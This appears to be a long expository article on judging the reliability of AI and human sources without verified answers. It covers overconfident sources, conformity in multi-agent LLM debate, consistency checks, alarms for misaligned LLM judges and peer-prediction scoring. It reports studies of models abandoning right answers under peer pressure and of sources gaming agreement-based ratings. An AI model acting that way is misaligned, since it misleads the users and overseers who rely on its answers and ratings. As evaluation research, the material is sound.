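The size of the match also depends on how much the sources differ in accuracy. A model's success at picking out one perfect peer when the other three are always wrong is no evidence that it could rank four peers who are right 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% of the time. With only two advisors, a learner who chose at random would favor the better one half the time. A learner can also rank advisors correctly while badly misjudging their accuracy, as does the learner who takes a 62.6% agreement rate to be the advisor's accuracy.

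Learners may also know whom to trust and still use the advice badly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisors. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, and in one of the two experiments they also read descriptions of their own and the advisors' strengths. They rightly relied more on some advisors than on others, but they still gave too much weight to their own judgments, which made them less accurate, especially with the better advisors.

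## Confidence, and the agent that is confidently wrong

Most sources can indicate how confident they are in an answer. A forecaster can attach a probability to a prediction, and a language model can be asked how sure it is. People who judge advisors without feedback use their own confidence as a guide, but this section is about how to interpret the source's confidence. That confidence is useful only if it is higher when the source is right than when it is wrong. If the user compares several sources, 90% from one must also mean roughly the same as 90% from another.

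A mismatched confidence scale is easier to correct than confidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a source reports 95% confidence on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and 85% on questions it gets right 60% of the time. A user with some verified answers can adjust those numbers to match the source's accuracy. If the source reports 95% every time, no adjustment will identify its mistakes.

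When all the votes come from one model, their confidence scores share a scale. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4.1-nano answered each prompt 16 times in eight classification tasks. Weighting the answers by the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, worked better than counting them equally.

Even one model's confidence scale can shift with how it is asked. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to give a number. The language of the question also matters. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages and found that their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 56 percentage points on average.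 The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers were off by 43 points. In English, the two measures were about equally accurate.

Most of these errors are toward overconfidence. On MMLU-Pro, the main models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) were right only 16% to 29% of the time, and all of them overstated their confidence, by amounts that varied with the task. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces this overconfidence to a small set of model components, which raise the stated confidence in whatever answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it is right.

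### How one overconfident source takes over a vote

Let A now be a source that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 99% sure. B and C are each right 80% of the time and always say 80%. All three err independently on questions with two possible answers. The user weights each vote by the log-odds of the stated confidence, which would be the best rule if the stated numbers were accurate:

- A's weight is ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60.
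- B and C each have a weight of ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, or 2.77 together.

A outweighs B and C even when they agree, so A decides every question and the group is right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote would be right when all three are right, when A and one other are right, or when only B and C are right:

0.6 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.832.

The weights therefore lower the group's accuracy by 23 percentage points. A wrongly overrules B and C on 25.6% of the questions and corrects a mistake they share on only 2.4%.

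A could claim less than 99% and still outvote B and C. They each have odds of four to one, which multiply to 16 to one when they agree, so any stated confidence above 16/17, or 94.1%, is enough. If A honestly said 60%, its weight would be 0.41 and it would only break ties between B and C, so the weighted vote would give the same answers as the plain majority.

### Three routes to an undeserved high rating

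The weighted vote produces wrong answers and also makes A look accurate. The group's answer always matches A's, so scoring the sources against the group's answers gives A 100%. B and C each agree with A on 56% of the questions, so they score 56%.

Persuasion can produce the same ratings without any weights. Suppose the sources discuss each question, and B adopts A's answer whenever the two disagree. The majority answer is then always A's, which is right only 60% of the time. From the answers given after the discussion, the three-source formula estimates accuracy at 100% for A and B and 56% for C. From the answers before it, the formula would have given the true figures of 60%, 80% and 80%. If B gave way in only half of the disagreements, the majority's accuracy would still drop from 83.2% to 71.6%.

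A may also make the same mistakes as the others. Suppose B and C are wrong on the same fifth of the questions, and A is wrong on those and another fifth. A then agrees with each of the others on 80% of the questions, and the formula rates A at 80% and B and C at 100%. All three give the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, even though no agent has persuaded another and A's confidence hasn't been used as a weight.

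### Taking the more confident of two people

Psychological experiments show how confidence can mislead even when people use the confidence scale in the same way. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 people work alone on a visual task, judging which of two brief displays contained an odd item. Koriat then formed hypothetical pairs of people with similar accuracy and adjusted their confidence ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread. For each question, the pair's answer was that of its more confident member.

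This rule was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair, and it beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%. The gains are small, but they required no discussion or verified answers.

Koriat also used questions about the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, including many chosen because most people get them wrong:

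| Whose answer | Questions most people got right | Questions most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The more confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| The better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| The less confident member | 79.2% | 31.9% |

On the questions that most people got wrong, following the less confident person would have been best, but a user without the answers can't tell which questions those are. Koriat's explanation is that people consult a few clues and feel sure when the clues all favor the same answer. Because people with similar experience draw on similar clues, confidence follows what most people would say. For example, when two people disagree about whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. Language models have a similar weakness, since their stated confidence follows agreement among models about as closely as it follows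 accuracy.

Real discussion made this worse. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat had 40 pairs of students judge lines individually and then agree on a joint answer. Joint answers were more accurate than individual ones on questions most people got right, and less accurate on questions most people got wrong. Discussion did not improve overall accuracy (57.7% before, 57.2% after), but it raised confidence. On questions most people got wrong, the pairs' confidence in their wrong joint answers averaged 80%, up from 72% when they judged alone.

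Confidence only partly explained whose answer won. When two students disagreed, the more confident one's answer prevailed 58% of the time on questions about lines and 65% of the time on true-or-false geography questions. Koriat also cites research in which people working on reasoning problems adopted the right answer after hearing a good argument, however confident they had been before. Questions about lines and geography, by contrast, offer few arguments that a listener can check on the spot.

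### When language models see each other's answers

Seeing other agents' answers can lead a model to abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 questions, showed them the answers of six invented peers, and asked again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were split, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were split, and 51.5% when all six were right.

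Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but their design probably exaggerates the difference. In the split panel, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making the panel unanimous therefore raised support for the right answer from three votes to six, but raised support for a wrong answer from one vote to six. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder, and that the peers gave no reasons.

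The average also hides large differences between models. This table puts two of their four models beside two from real debates, in which three copies of one model exchanged arguments:

| Model and setting | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, six unanimous peers | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, six unanimous peers | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, debate | 18.4% | 12.2% |
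| gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, debate | 3.1% | 16.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answer. The debate figures count majority answers and come from *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026).

Whether a discussion helps depends on these two rates and on how often the group is right at the start. A group that starts out right on 80% of questions has four right answers for every wrong one, so its correction rate must be four times its abandonment rate for it to break even. In 6,525 debates among open models, Li, Liu and Yuen counted 251 right majorities that turned wrong and 804 wrong majorities that turned right, so debate raised accuracy by 8.5 points.

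*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. For two small models, debate among three copies of the model beat a vote on their first answers by 1.2 points. For a third, debate did not reliably beat the vote. Part of the difference may be that Batra and colleagues kept only questions where every copy gave readable answers both before and after the debate, because unreadable first answers can make a debate look more useful than it is.

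Debate had a clearer effect on unanimous mistakes in their study. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, they had 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone.

Many of the models also changed their answers before doing any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues made the models answer right after reading their peers' messages. In 49% to 65% of the cases where a model went on to change its answer, this early answer was already the new one. The explanation a model writes after changing its answer is therefore weak evidence that it checked anything.

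Peers' reasoning influences models, but not always for the better. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which a model switched to a peer's answer only after seeing the peer's full reasoning. In 30% of them the model went from wrong to right, in 34% from right to wrong, and in the rest from one wrong answer to another. Speaking order also matters. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer at most 17% of the time when it spoke first, but 24% to 62% of the time when it spoke last.

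Stated confidence seems to matter less in these groups than it does among people. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found that letting agents see each other's confidence had no significant effect on accuracy. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, also found that hiding confidence made no difference to how often groups settled on a wrong answer. These models responded instead to how many peers agreed. A confidently wrong agent is therefore most dangerous in such a group once another agent agrees with it.

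Discussion inflates agents' confidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended with a right answer and by 10.5 points, to nearly 90%, in those that ended with a wrong one. If a user weights votes by confidence after a discussion, a wrong answer can therefore gain weight both because an agent was confident to begin with and because the discussion made it more confident.

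A good reputation adds to an agent's influence. Batra and colleagues found that describing a peer's track record as strong or poor influenced all three models more than describing the peer as a professor or a member of the public. Relying on a track record is sensible if the record is genuine. But if a source earned its record by being scored against answers it had talked others into, the record will help it persuade them again.

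Most of these experiments used models with ten billion parameters or fewer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested newer models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, on opinion questions. The models kept their original option in 92% to 97% of comparisons, even after hostile exchanges. This suggests that newer models may be harder to sway, although opinion questions have no right answer to abandon, and a model that is hard to sway can also keep its wrong answers.

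### Do stronger or more varied groups resist?

Stronger agents are more likely to reach the right answer when the majority is wrong. Wu and colleagues gave teams of agents logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Against a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30%, compared with 4% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On the smallest puzzles, agents' average accuracy rose from 35% before the debate to 77% after it. Some of that gain may come from the extra time spent on each puzzle, and logic puzzles suit debate unusually well because a listener can check an argument step by step.

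Variety modestly helped Wu and colleagues' teams when the members were strong, but it did not make up for weak members. In other studies, mixing models reduced accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B judged answers correctly 87.8% of the time alone, but the best team that combined it with two other small models reached only 84.5%. On questions about common misconceptions, Hu's mixed groups were right 60% to 66% of the time, while their best member was right 71% to 77%.

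Adding agents did not help either. Hu found that groups that began mostly wrong usually ended in a wrong consensus, whether they had 6 agents or 24. A minority with the right answer lost 71% to 100% of the time. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model debate hard mathematics and science questions. In the worst case, the copies abandoned 70% of their right answers. Debate used two to three times as much text as having each copy revise alone, with equal or lower accuracy.

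In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams that were told who their expert was still underperformed by 6% to 41%, and larger teams did worse, because members compromised instead of following the expert. Compromising also made it harder for a hostile member to mislead the teams.

### Remedies, tested on the example

The three routes need different remedies. This table shows how often the group of A, B and C is right under each remedy. In the first column of results, the user weights votes by stated confidence. In the second, B has adopted all of A's answers, and in the third, B and C are wrong only where A is wrong too. When no remedy is applied, the second and third columns use a plain majority vote.

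| Remedy | Confidence sets the weights | B adopts A's answers | Mistakes already shared | Needs verified answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 80% | |
| Use answers recorded before discussion | 60% | 83.2% | 80% | No |
| Give every source the same average confidence | 83.2% | 60% | 80% | No |
| Cap confidence at 90% | 83.2% | 60% | 80% | No |
| Replace stated confidence with measured accuracy | 83.2% | 80% | 80% | Yes |
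| Penalize confident errors | 83.2% if A then says 60% | Depends on whether B still follows A | 80% | Yes |

Recording the first answers completely undoes persuasion in the example, but a user who always kept them would also lose the corrections. In Li, Liu and Yuen's debates, doing so would have preserved the 251 right majorities but lost the 804 corrections. It is better to let the agents discuss, and to use their first answers to estimate reliability and count how many sources independently support a claim.

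Hu points out that blocking only the harmful changes is hard, because a change does harm exactly when the first answer was right. A filter therefore has to distinguish right first answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best signals from the models themselves scored between 0.64 and 0.89 at this task. Hu estimates that a filter would need to score about 0.96 to prevent groups from collapsing into a wrong consensus.

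Instructing the models cannot replace a filter. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect before finalizing their answers, the models abandoned right answers less often when the panel was unanimously wrong (41% instead of 64%), but they also accepted fewer corrections when it was unanimously right (33% instead of 53%). *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that promising agents a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, which in many cases became more common.

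Adjusting every source to the same average confidence, as Koriat did, removes A's advantage without any verified answers. So does capping confidence, if the cap is low enough. A 95% cap is too high, because A's weight is then 2.94, still more than B and C's combined 2.77. Both remedies also discard real expertise. If A were right 99% of the time, following it would be best, and either remedy would lower the group's accuracy from 99% to 95.7%. In this group, a 90% cap improves accuracy whenever A's true accuracy is below 94.1%.

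Measuring accuracy on a small anchor set of verified questions is often enough to tell a real expert from a false one. A source that is right 60% of the time will get at least 19 of 20 such questions right only about once in 2,000 attempts. When B has adopted A's answers, checking also shows that B is now right only 60% of the time, so C gets the deciding vote. The user could instead estimate accuracy from how often the sources' recorded first answers agree. This method needs no verified answers, but it fails when the sources share mistakes.

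A penalty for confident errors works by giving the source a reason to be honest about its confidence. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A's average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.99² = 0.39, while B's is 0.16. Someone who guessed and admitted it by saying 50% would get 0.25. If A said 60%, its penalty would drop to 0.24. A model that doesn't respond to incentives needs training instead. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training models to state calibrated confidence and to use each other's confidence in debate, with a reward that depends on correct answers.

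The penalty backfires if the group's consensus replaces the verified answers. Once B has adopted A's answers, A is never wrong by the majority's standard, and its average penalty is only 0.0001. C, the most accurate source left, has the highest penalty of the three, at 0.30.

No remedy in the table raises the last column above 80%, because on a fifth of the questions none of the sources has the right answer. Verified answers can at least reveal the problem. A random sample of 20 questions would include four of these on average, and would include none only about 1% of the time.

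## Consistency of a single source, and what contradictions prove

A user without verified answers can still check whether a source is consistent. *Self-consistency* means that the source gives the same answer when asked the same question again. This is only a hint that the answer is right, since someone could name Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times and be wrong each time. *Logical consistency* means that the source's answers to different questions can all be true together. If any of the source's answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong.

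### How often a repeated answer is wrong

Giving the same answer repeatedly is a hint that a source knows the answer, because a source that guesses among four options will seldom pick the same one every time. But a source with a fixed misconception will also repeat its answer.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well a model's consistency predicts that its answer is correct. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people put hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics problems to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and its two smaller versions. They collected 50 answers to each question, 265,000 in all. The table shows the science results. An answer counts as highly consistent if at least 80% of the 50 attempts gave it. The last column follows from the other three.

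| Model | Wrong overall | Highly consistent | Wrong when highly consistent | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but the highly consistent ones were wrong almost as often as its answers overall. Consistency was a better guide to correctness for the mid-sized model, especially when it reasoned step by step. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude models on 48 science questions. Opus 4.7 was highly consistent on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of the highly consistent answers were wrong. A few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make consistent answers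 look less accurate than they are.

Consistency was more useful for deciding how many answers to collect. A program that stopped asking once the answers agreed needed about 20 attempts per question instead of 50, and its majority answers were wrong no more often. Using consistency to decide which model to ask did not help. Passing inconsistent questions up to larger models gave the right answer at most 36% of the time, compared with 40% for always using the mid-sized model.

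### When more answers make things worse

Asking a model the same question many times reveals its most common answer, which helps only if that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Choosing the most common answer over many attempts is then almost always wrong, which is worse than relying on a single attempt. If the two percentages were swapped, the same method would almost always be right.

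On hard questions, an answer that a model gives consistently is often wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. It still raised average accuracy slightly (from 34% to 37% for Qwen) because it helped a lot on a few questions. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the majority was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's majority was right 28.6% of the time on the questions where its answers agreed most, which was less often than on those where they agreed least.

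Reasoning makes a model's mistakes more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the rest of the model the same. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without.

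Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell from 37% to 14% on average. Users of a reasoning model therefore have fewer mistakes to find, but repeating a question is less likely to reveal them. Althoubi cites work by Tan and colleagues (2025) on a detector that checks whether repeated answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 on mistakes that varied between attempts and 0.46 on mistakes that the model repeated every time.

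Repetition can still be useful, because the alternatives may be worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an on-device Apple language model whose stated confidence averages about 99%. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, that confidence scored 0.53 on factual questions and 0.52 on reasoning problems. Comparing five repeated answers beat the best low-compute signal from a single answer by 0.19 on factual questions and 0.11 on reasoning problems.

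### Asking in a different way

A stricter test is to change something that shouldn't affect the answer, as Ding did by reordering the options of 48 science questions. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed the same under every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Some of their apparent certainty therefore came from a tendency to choose particular letters. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%, although the size of the drop is very uncertain with so few questions.

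*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would keep a right answer under pressure. It used 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the context showed other agents agreeing on the wrong mathematician as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union.

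Xu and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which answers would survive. For each question they wrote about eight others on related facts, such as the career of the person in the answer, and asked each of them ten times. Their score is

(share of right answers to the main question) × (geometric mean of the shares of right answers to the related questions).

The geometric mean penalizes gaps in knowledge more than a plain average does. If a model always gets the main question right but gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, it scores 0.52, although the plain average of the four is 0.70. If it always gets even one related question wrong, it scores zero.

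When wrong peers pressured the Qwen3 model, its accuracy fell by 17.6% on the third or so of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8% on those with the lowest. The score therefore distinguishes firm answers from fragile ones. But calculating it requires verified answers to all the questions involved. Every main answer in this comparison was also right to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could be equally firm about a falsehood that fits well with its other mistaken beliefs.

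### Counting contradictions

Contradictions can show that a source made mistakes even when no verified answers are available. Suppose a source judges 100 claims and the negation of each, so exactly one claim in each pair is true. It accepts both claims in 8 pairs and rejects both in 5, so it made exactly one mistake in each of those 13 pairs. In each of the other 87 pairs, it accepted one claim and rejected the other, so its two verdicts are either both right or both wrong. At least 13 of the 200 verdicts are therefore wrong and at least 13 are right, which puts the source's accuracy between 6.5% and 93.5%.

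Gorbett and colleagues extend this count to the mistakes that two sources share. If both sources accept "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they have accepted the same false claim, even if we don't know which one is false. The share of contradictory pairs that both sources accept, which Gorbett and colleagues call the "consistency floor", is a minimum for their rate of false agreement. Calculating it doesn't require assuming that the sources err independently, unlike the methods that estimate accuracy from agreement.

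In their example, two sources judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of the 10, they also both accept the true claim, so the user can be certain of 6 false agreements. In the other 4, they both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip.

Flips are invisible because they look exactly like right answers. A source that flips the pair about sixty-one accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller". A source that knows the answer accepts "smaller" and rejects "larger". Each has accepted one claim and rejected its opposite, and only someone who knows which number is larger can tell them apart. Suppose the two sources in the example also give the right verdicts together in 80 pairs, and accept no claim in common in the remaining 10. The user would then see this:

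| What the user sees | Pairs | False agreements among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources accept both claims | 6 | 6 |
| Both accept the same claim and reject its opposite | 84 | 4, but the user can't rule out anything from 0 to 84 |
| The sources accept no claim in common | 10 | 0 |

Given only these verdicts, the rate of false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts can narrow this range without an assumption about which claims are true.

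The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on the kind of mistake a model makes. In the yes-or-no answers of 15 open-weight models, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. But these models tended to answer yes too often, which produces many contradictions. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the share fell to between 30% and 78%. For classifiers they trained on the models' internal activations, using both claims of each pair, the share ranged from 5% to 77%.

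A developer could bring the floor close to zero by training a model to always accept exactly one claim of each pair. If the model became no more accurate, its mistakes would just be flips instead of contradictions. A low floor is therefore reassuring only if nobody has trained the sources to avoid contradictions.

The pairs also have to be real opposites. A program that writes them might pair "Light behaves as a wave" with "Light behaves as particles". If two sources accept both statements, they are right, but the count would record a false agreement.

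### An alarm based on disagreement

Two sources can also contradict each other, which proves that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two judges mark the same 100 claims true or false and disagree on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 30, so together they made at least 30 mistakes. If both had scored above 85%, they would have made fewer than 30 in total, so at least one scored 85% or lower.

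Corrada-Emmanuel turns this reasoning into a general alarm, which *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes most simply. A program lists every set of scores that is compatible with the observed answers and gives a warning if none of them meets the user's standard. For the two judges, let x be the number of disagreements on which the first judge is wrong, and w the number of agreed answers that are wrong. Then

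first judge's score = 100 − w − x,

second judge's score = 70 − w + x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 30 and w anything from 0 to 70, there are 31 × 71 = 2,201 possible pairs of scores. These are a few of them:

| Agreed answers that are wrong (w) | Disagreements the first judge gets wrong (x) | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| 0 | 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | 15 | 80% | 80% |
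| 40 | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 70 | 15 | 15% | 15% |

If the user requires 90% from both judges, no pair of scores qualifies and the alarm sounds. If the user requires 80%, 36 of the 2,201 pairs qualify, so the alarm does not sound. This is no evidence that the judges meet the standard, because the other 2,165 pairs are also possible. In the last row of the table, the judges agree on 70 wrong answers, and the user cannot tell this from their verdicts.

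More generally, if two judges disagree on a share d of questions, at least one of them is right on at most 1 − d/2 of the questions. This also holds for questions with more than two options, where both judges may be wrong when they disagree. Like the consistency floor, this limit doesn't depend on how the judges' mistakes are related, because the list includes every possible pattern of mistakes.

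The alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault, and the fault may lie with the questions. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this point to human experts. In MT-Bench, a collection of comparisons between chatbot replies, the experts agree about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on 20% of the comparisons, they can't both be more than 90% accurate, whatever the right answers are. There may also be no right answer when people judge how well a chatbot plays a role.

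### What the judges' totals can prove

Sometimes the alarm needs only each grader's totals, not a question-by-question comparison. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) had three language models grade another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Each grader had to correctly grade more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 wrong and 47 right.

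Those totals prove that at least one of the two graders failed. Mistral Large could have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if there were at most 53 wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo could have approved more than half of the right answers only if there were at most 93 right answers. If both had done so, there would have been at most 146 answers, but there were 281.

The answer key shows that Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo both failed the standard. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo approved 21 of the 44 right ones. Claude Haiku, the last of the three graders, met the standard. When the program compared Claude Haiku with Mistral Large, the alarm did not go off, even though Mistral Large had failed.

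Totals can also hide disagreement. If two judges each accept 50 of 100 claims but never the same ones, they disagree on every claim and can't both be right more than half the time. Comparing their answers claim by claim reveals this.

With more than two possible grades, it is easy to make mistakes in listing the possibilities. Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 papers apply the alarm to 25 MT-Bench comparisons, in which GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors each chose the first reply, the second reply or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would sound for any standard above 46%, but this figure appears to be wrong. The two judges disagreed on 9 of the 25 comparisons, and the published counts are compatible with these results:

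| Correct grade | Comparisons | Authors right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second reply better | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Tie | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Both judges here are right at least 60% of the time on every grade, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off. The method is sound, but it is guaranteed to have no false alarms only if the list of possibilities is complete.

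### Using logical rules to estimate accuracy

Many contradictions together can suggest which source is making the errors, though a single contradiction between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to NELL, a system that sorts phrases from the web into categories. The paper uses two kinds of rules. Some categories exclude each other, so nothing is both a city and an animal, and some contain others, so every cat is an animal.

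Suppose several programs call "Lyon" a city and one calls it an animal. If Lyon is a city, the animal verdict breaks a rule, so the method raises its estimate of that program's error rate and gives less weight to its votes on other phrases. As in the Dawid–Skene algorithm, the estimated answers and error rates must be consistent with each other. Platanios and colleagues treat the rules as strong preferences and search for the answers and error rates that break them as little as possible. This flexibility is useful because some real phrases break the rules, such as "Turkey", which can mean a country or a bird.

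They tested the method on 553,940 phrases and six programs, and compared its estimates with the programs' true error rates. With seven mutually exclusive categories, its estimates were about a third closer to the true rates than those of the next-best method. With eleven categories and both kinds of rules, they were 38% closer. On two other full datasets without such rules, the method still came first, but by only 12% and 5%. This suggests that much of its advantage came from the rules, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

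Rules like these can also help show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong, which agreement alone can't. Suppose the programs classify Lyon as a city, but not as an animal or a lake. If they were always wrong, Lyon would be both an animal and a lake, which the rules forbid. The user therefore no longer has to assume that most programs do better than chance. Pairs of opposite claims can't distinguish the two cases, because reversing both verdicts still leaves one claim accepted and one rejected.

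The method misses mistakes that break no rule. If every program calls Lake Geneva a city and not a lake, the verdicts are consistent and the programs agree, so the method does not lower its estimate of their accuracy.

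## Scoring rules that reward honest answers without an answer key

The methods so far estimate reliability from answers that the sources would have given anyway. But sources that gain from a good rating may change their answers to get one. *Peer prediction* scores a source by how well its answers help to predict other sources' answers. Its designers try to choose a scoring rule under which honest answers score highest.

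### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme gives two sources one point each whenever their answers match. The ESP Game, an online game from 2004, used this scheme to get people to label images. Suppose again that A is right 90% of the time and B 80%, and that half the claims are true. If they answer honestly and independently, they each get the point on 74% of the claims. If both mark every claim true without reading any of them, they get it on all of them.

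Sources that have never coordinated face a similar temptation. Suppose 90% of the claims are true and two sources are each right 80% of the time, on true and false claims alike. One of them examines a claim and concludes it is false. Because false claims are rare, the claim still has a 69% chance of being true, and the other source has a 61.5% chance of marking it true. The first source therefore earns more by marking it true, against its own judgment.

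Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this second problem in 2005. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes their scheme as the first without verification in which honesty is strictly the best response to honest peers. The scheme converts each answer into a forecast of what the other source will say, and scores the forecast. In the example, "true" becomes a 78.4% forecast that the peer will say "true", and "false" becomes a 61.5% forecast that the peer will say "true". These forecasts are correct if the source answered honestly. A rule that rewards accurate forecasts, such as the logarithm of the probability given to the peer's actual answer, therefore gives honest answers the highest expected score.

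But the designer has to know those percentages in advance, and sources still score higher by marking everything true than by answering honestly. With the logarithmic rule, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, two honest sources average −0.56 and two that always say "true" get −0.24. Always saying "true" is also an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither source can gain by changing its behavior alone. This equilibrium is uninformative because the answers don't depend on the claims. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that in the simplest setting, where two sources answer one yes-or-no question and report nothing else, every scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that scores higher.

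According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), the designer can manage without knowing the percentages by asking the sources either to predict each other's answers or to answer many questions.

### Asking for predictions as well as answers

Drazen Prelec took the first route in 2004 with the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) works through an example, the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

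| | People who answer yes | People who answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 60% | 40% |
| Their prediction of the share answering yes | 90% | 60% |
| Their prediction of the share answering no | 10% | 40% |

The first part of a person's score is the logarithm of the actual share of people who gave their answer divided by the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. "No" is more common than people predicted and scores 0.83, while "yes" scores −0.24. The second part deducts points for inaccurate predictions. Those who answered "no" predicted the shares exactly and lose nothing, while those who answered "yes" lose another 0.31.

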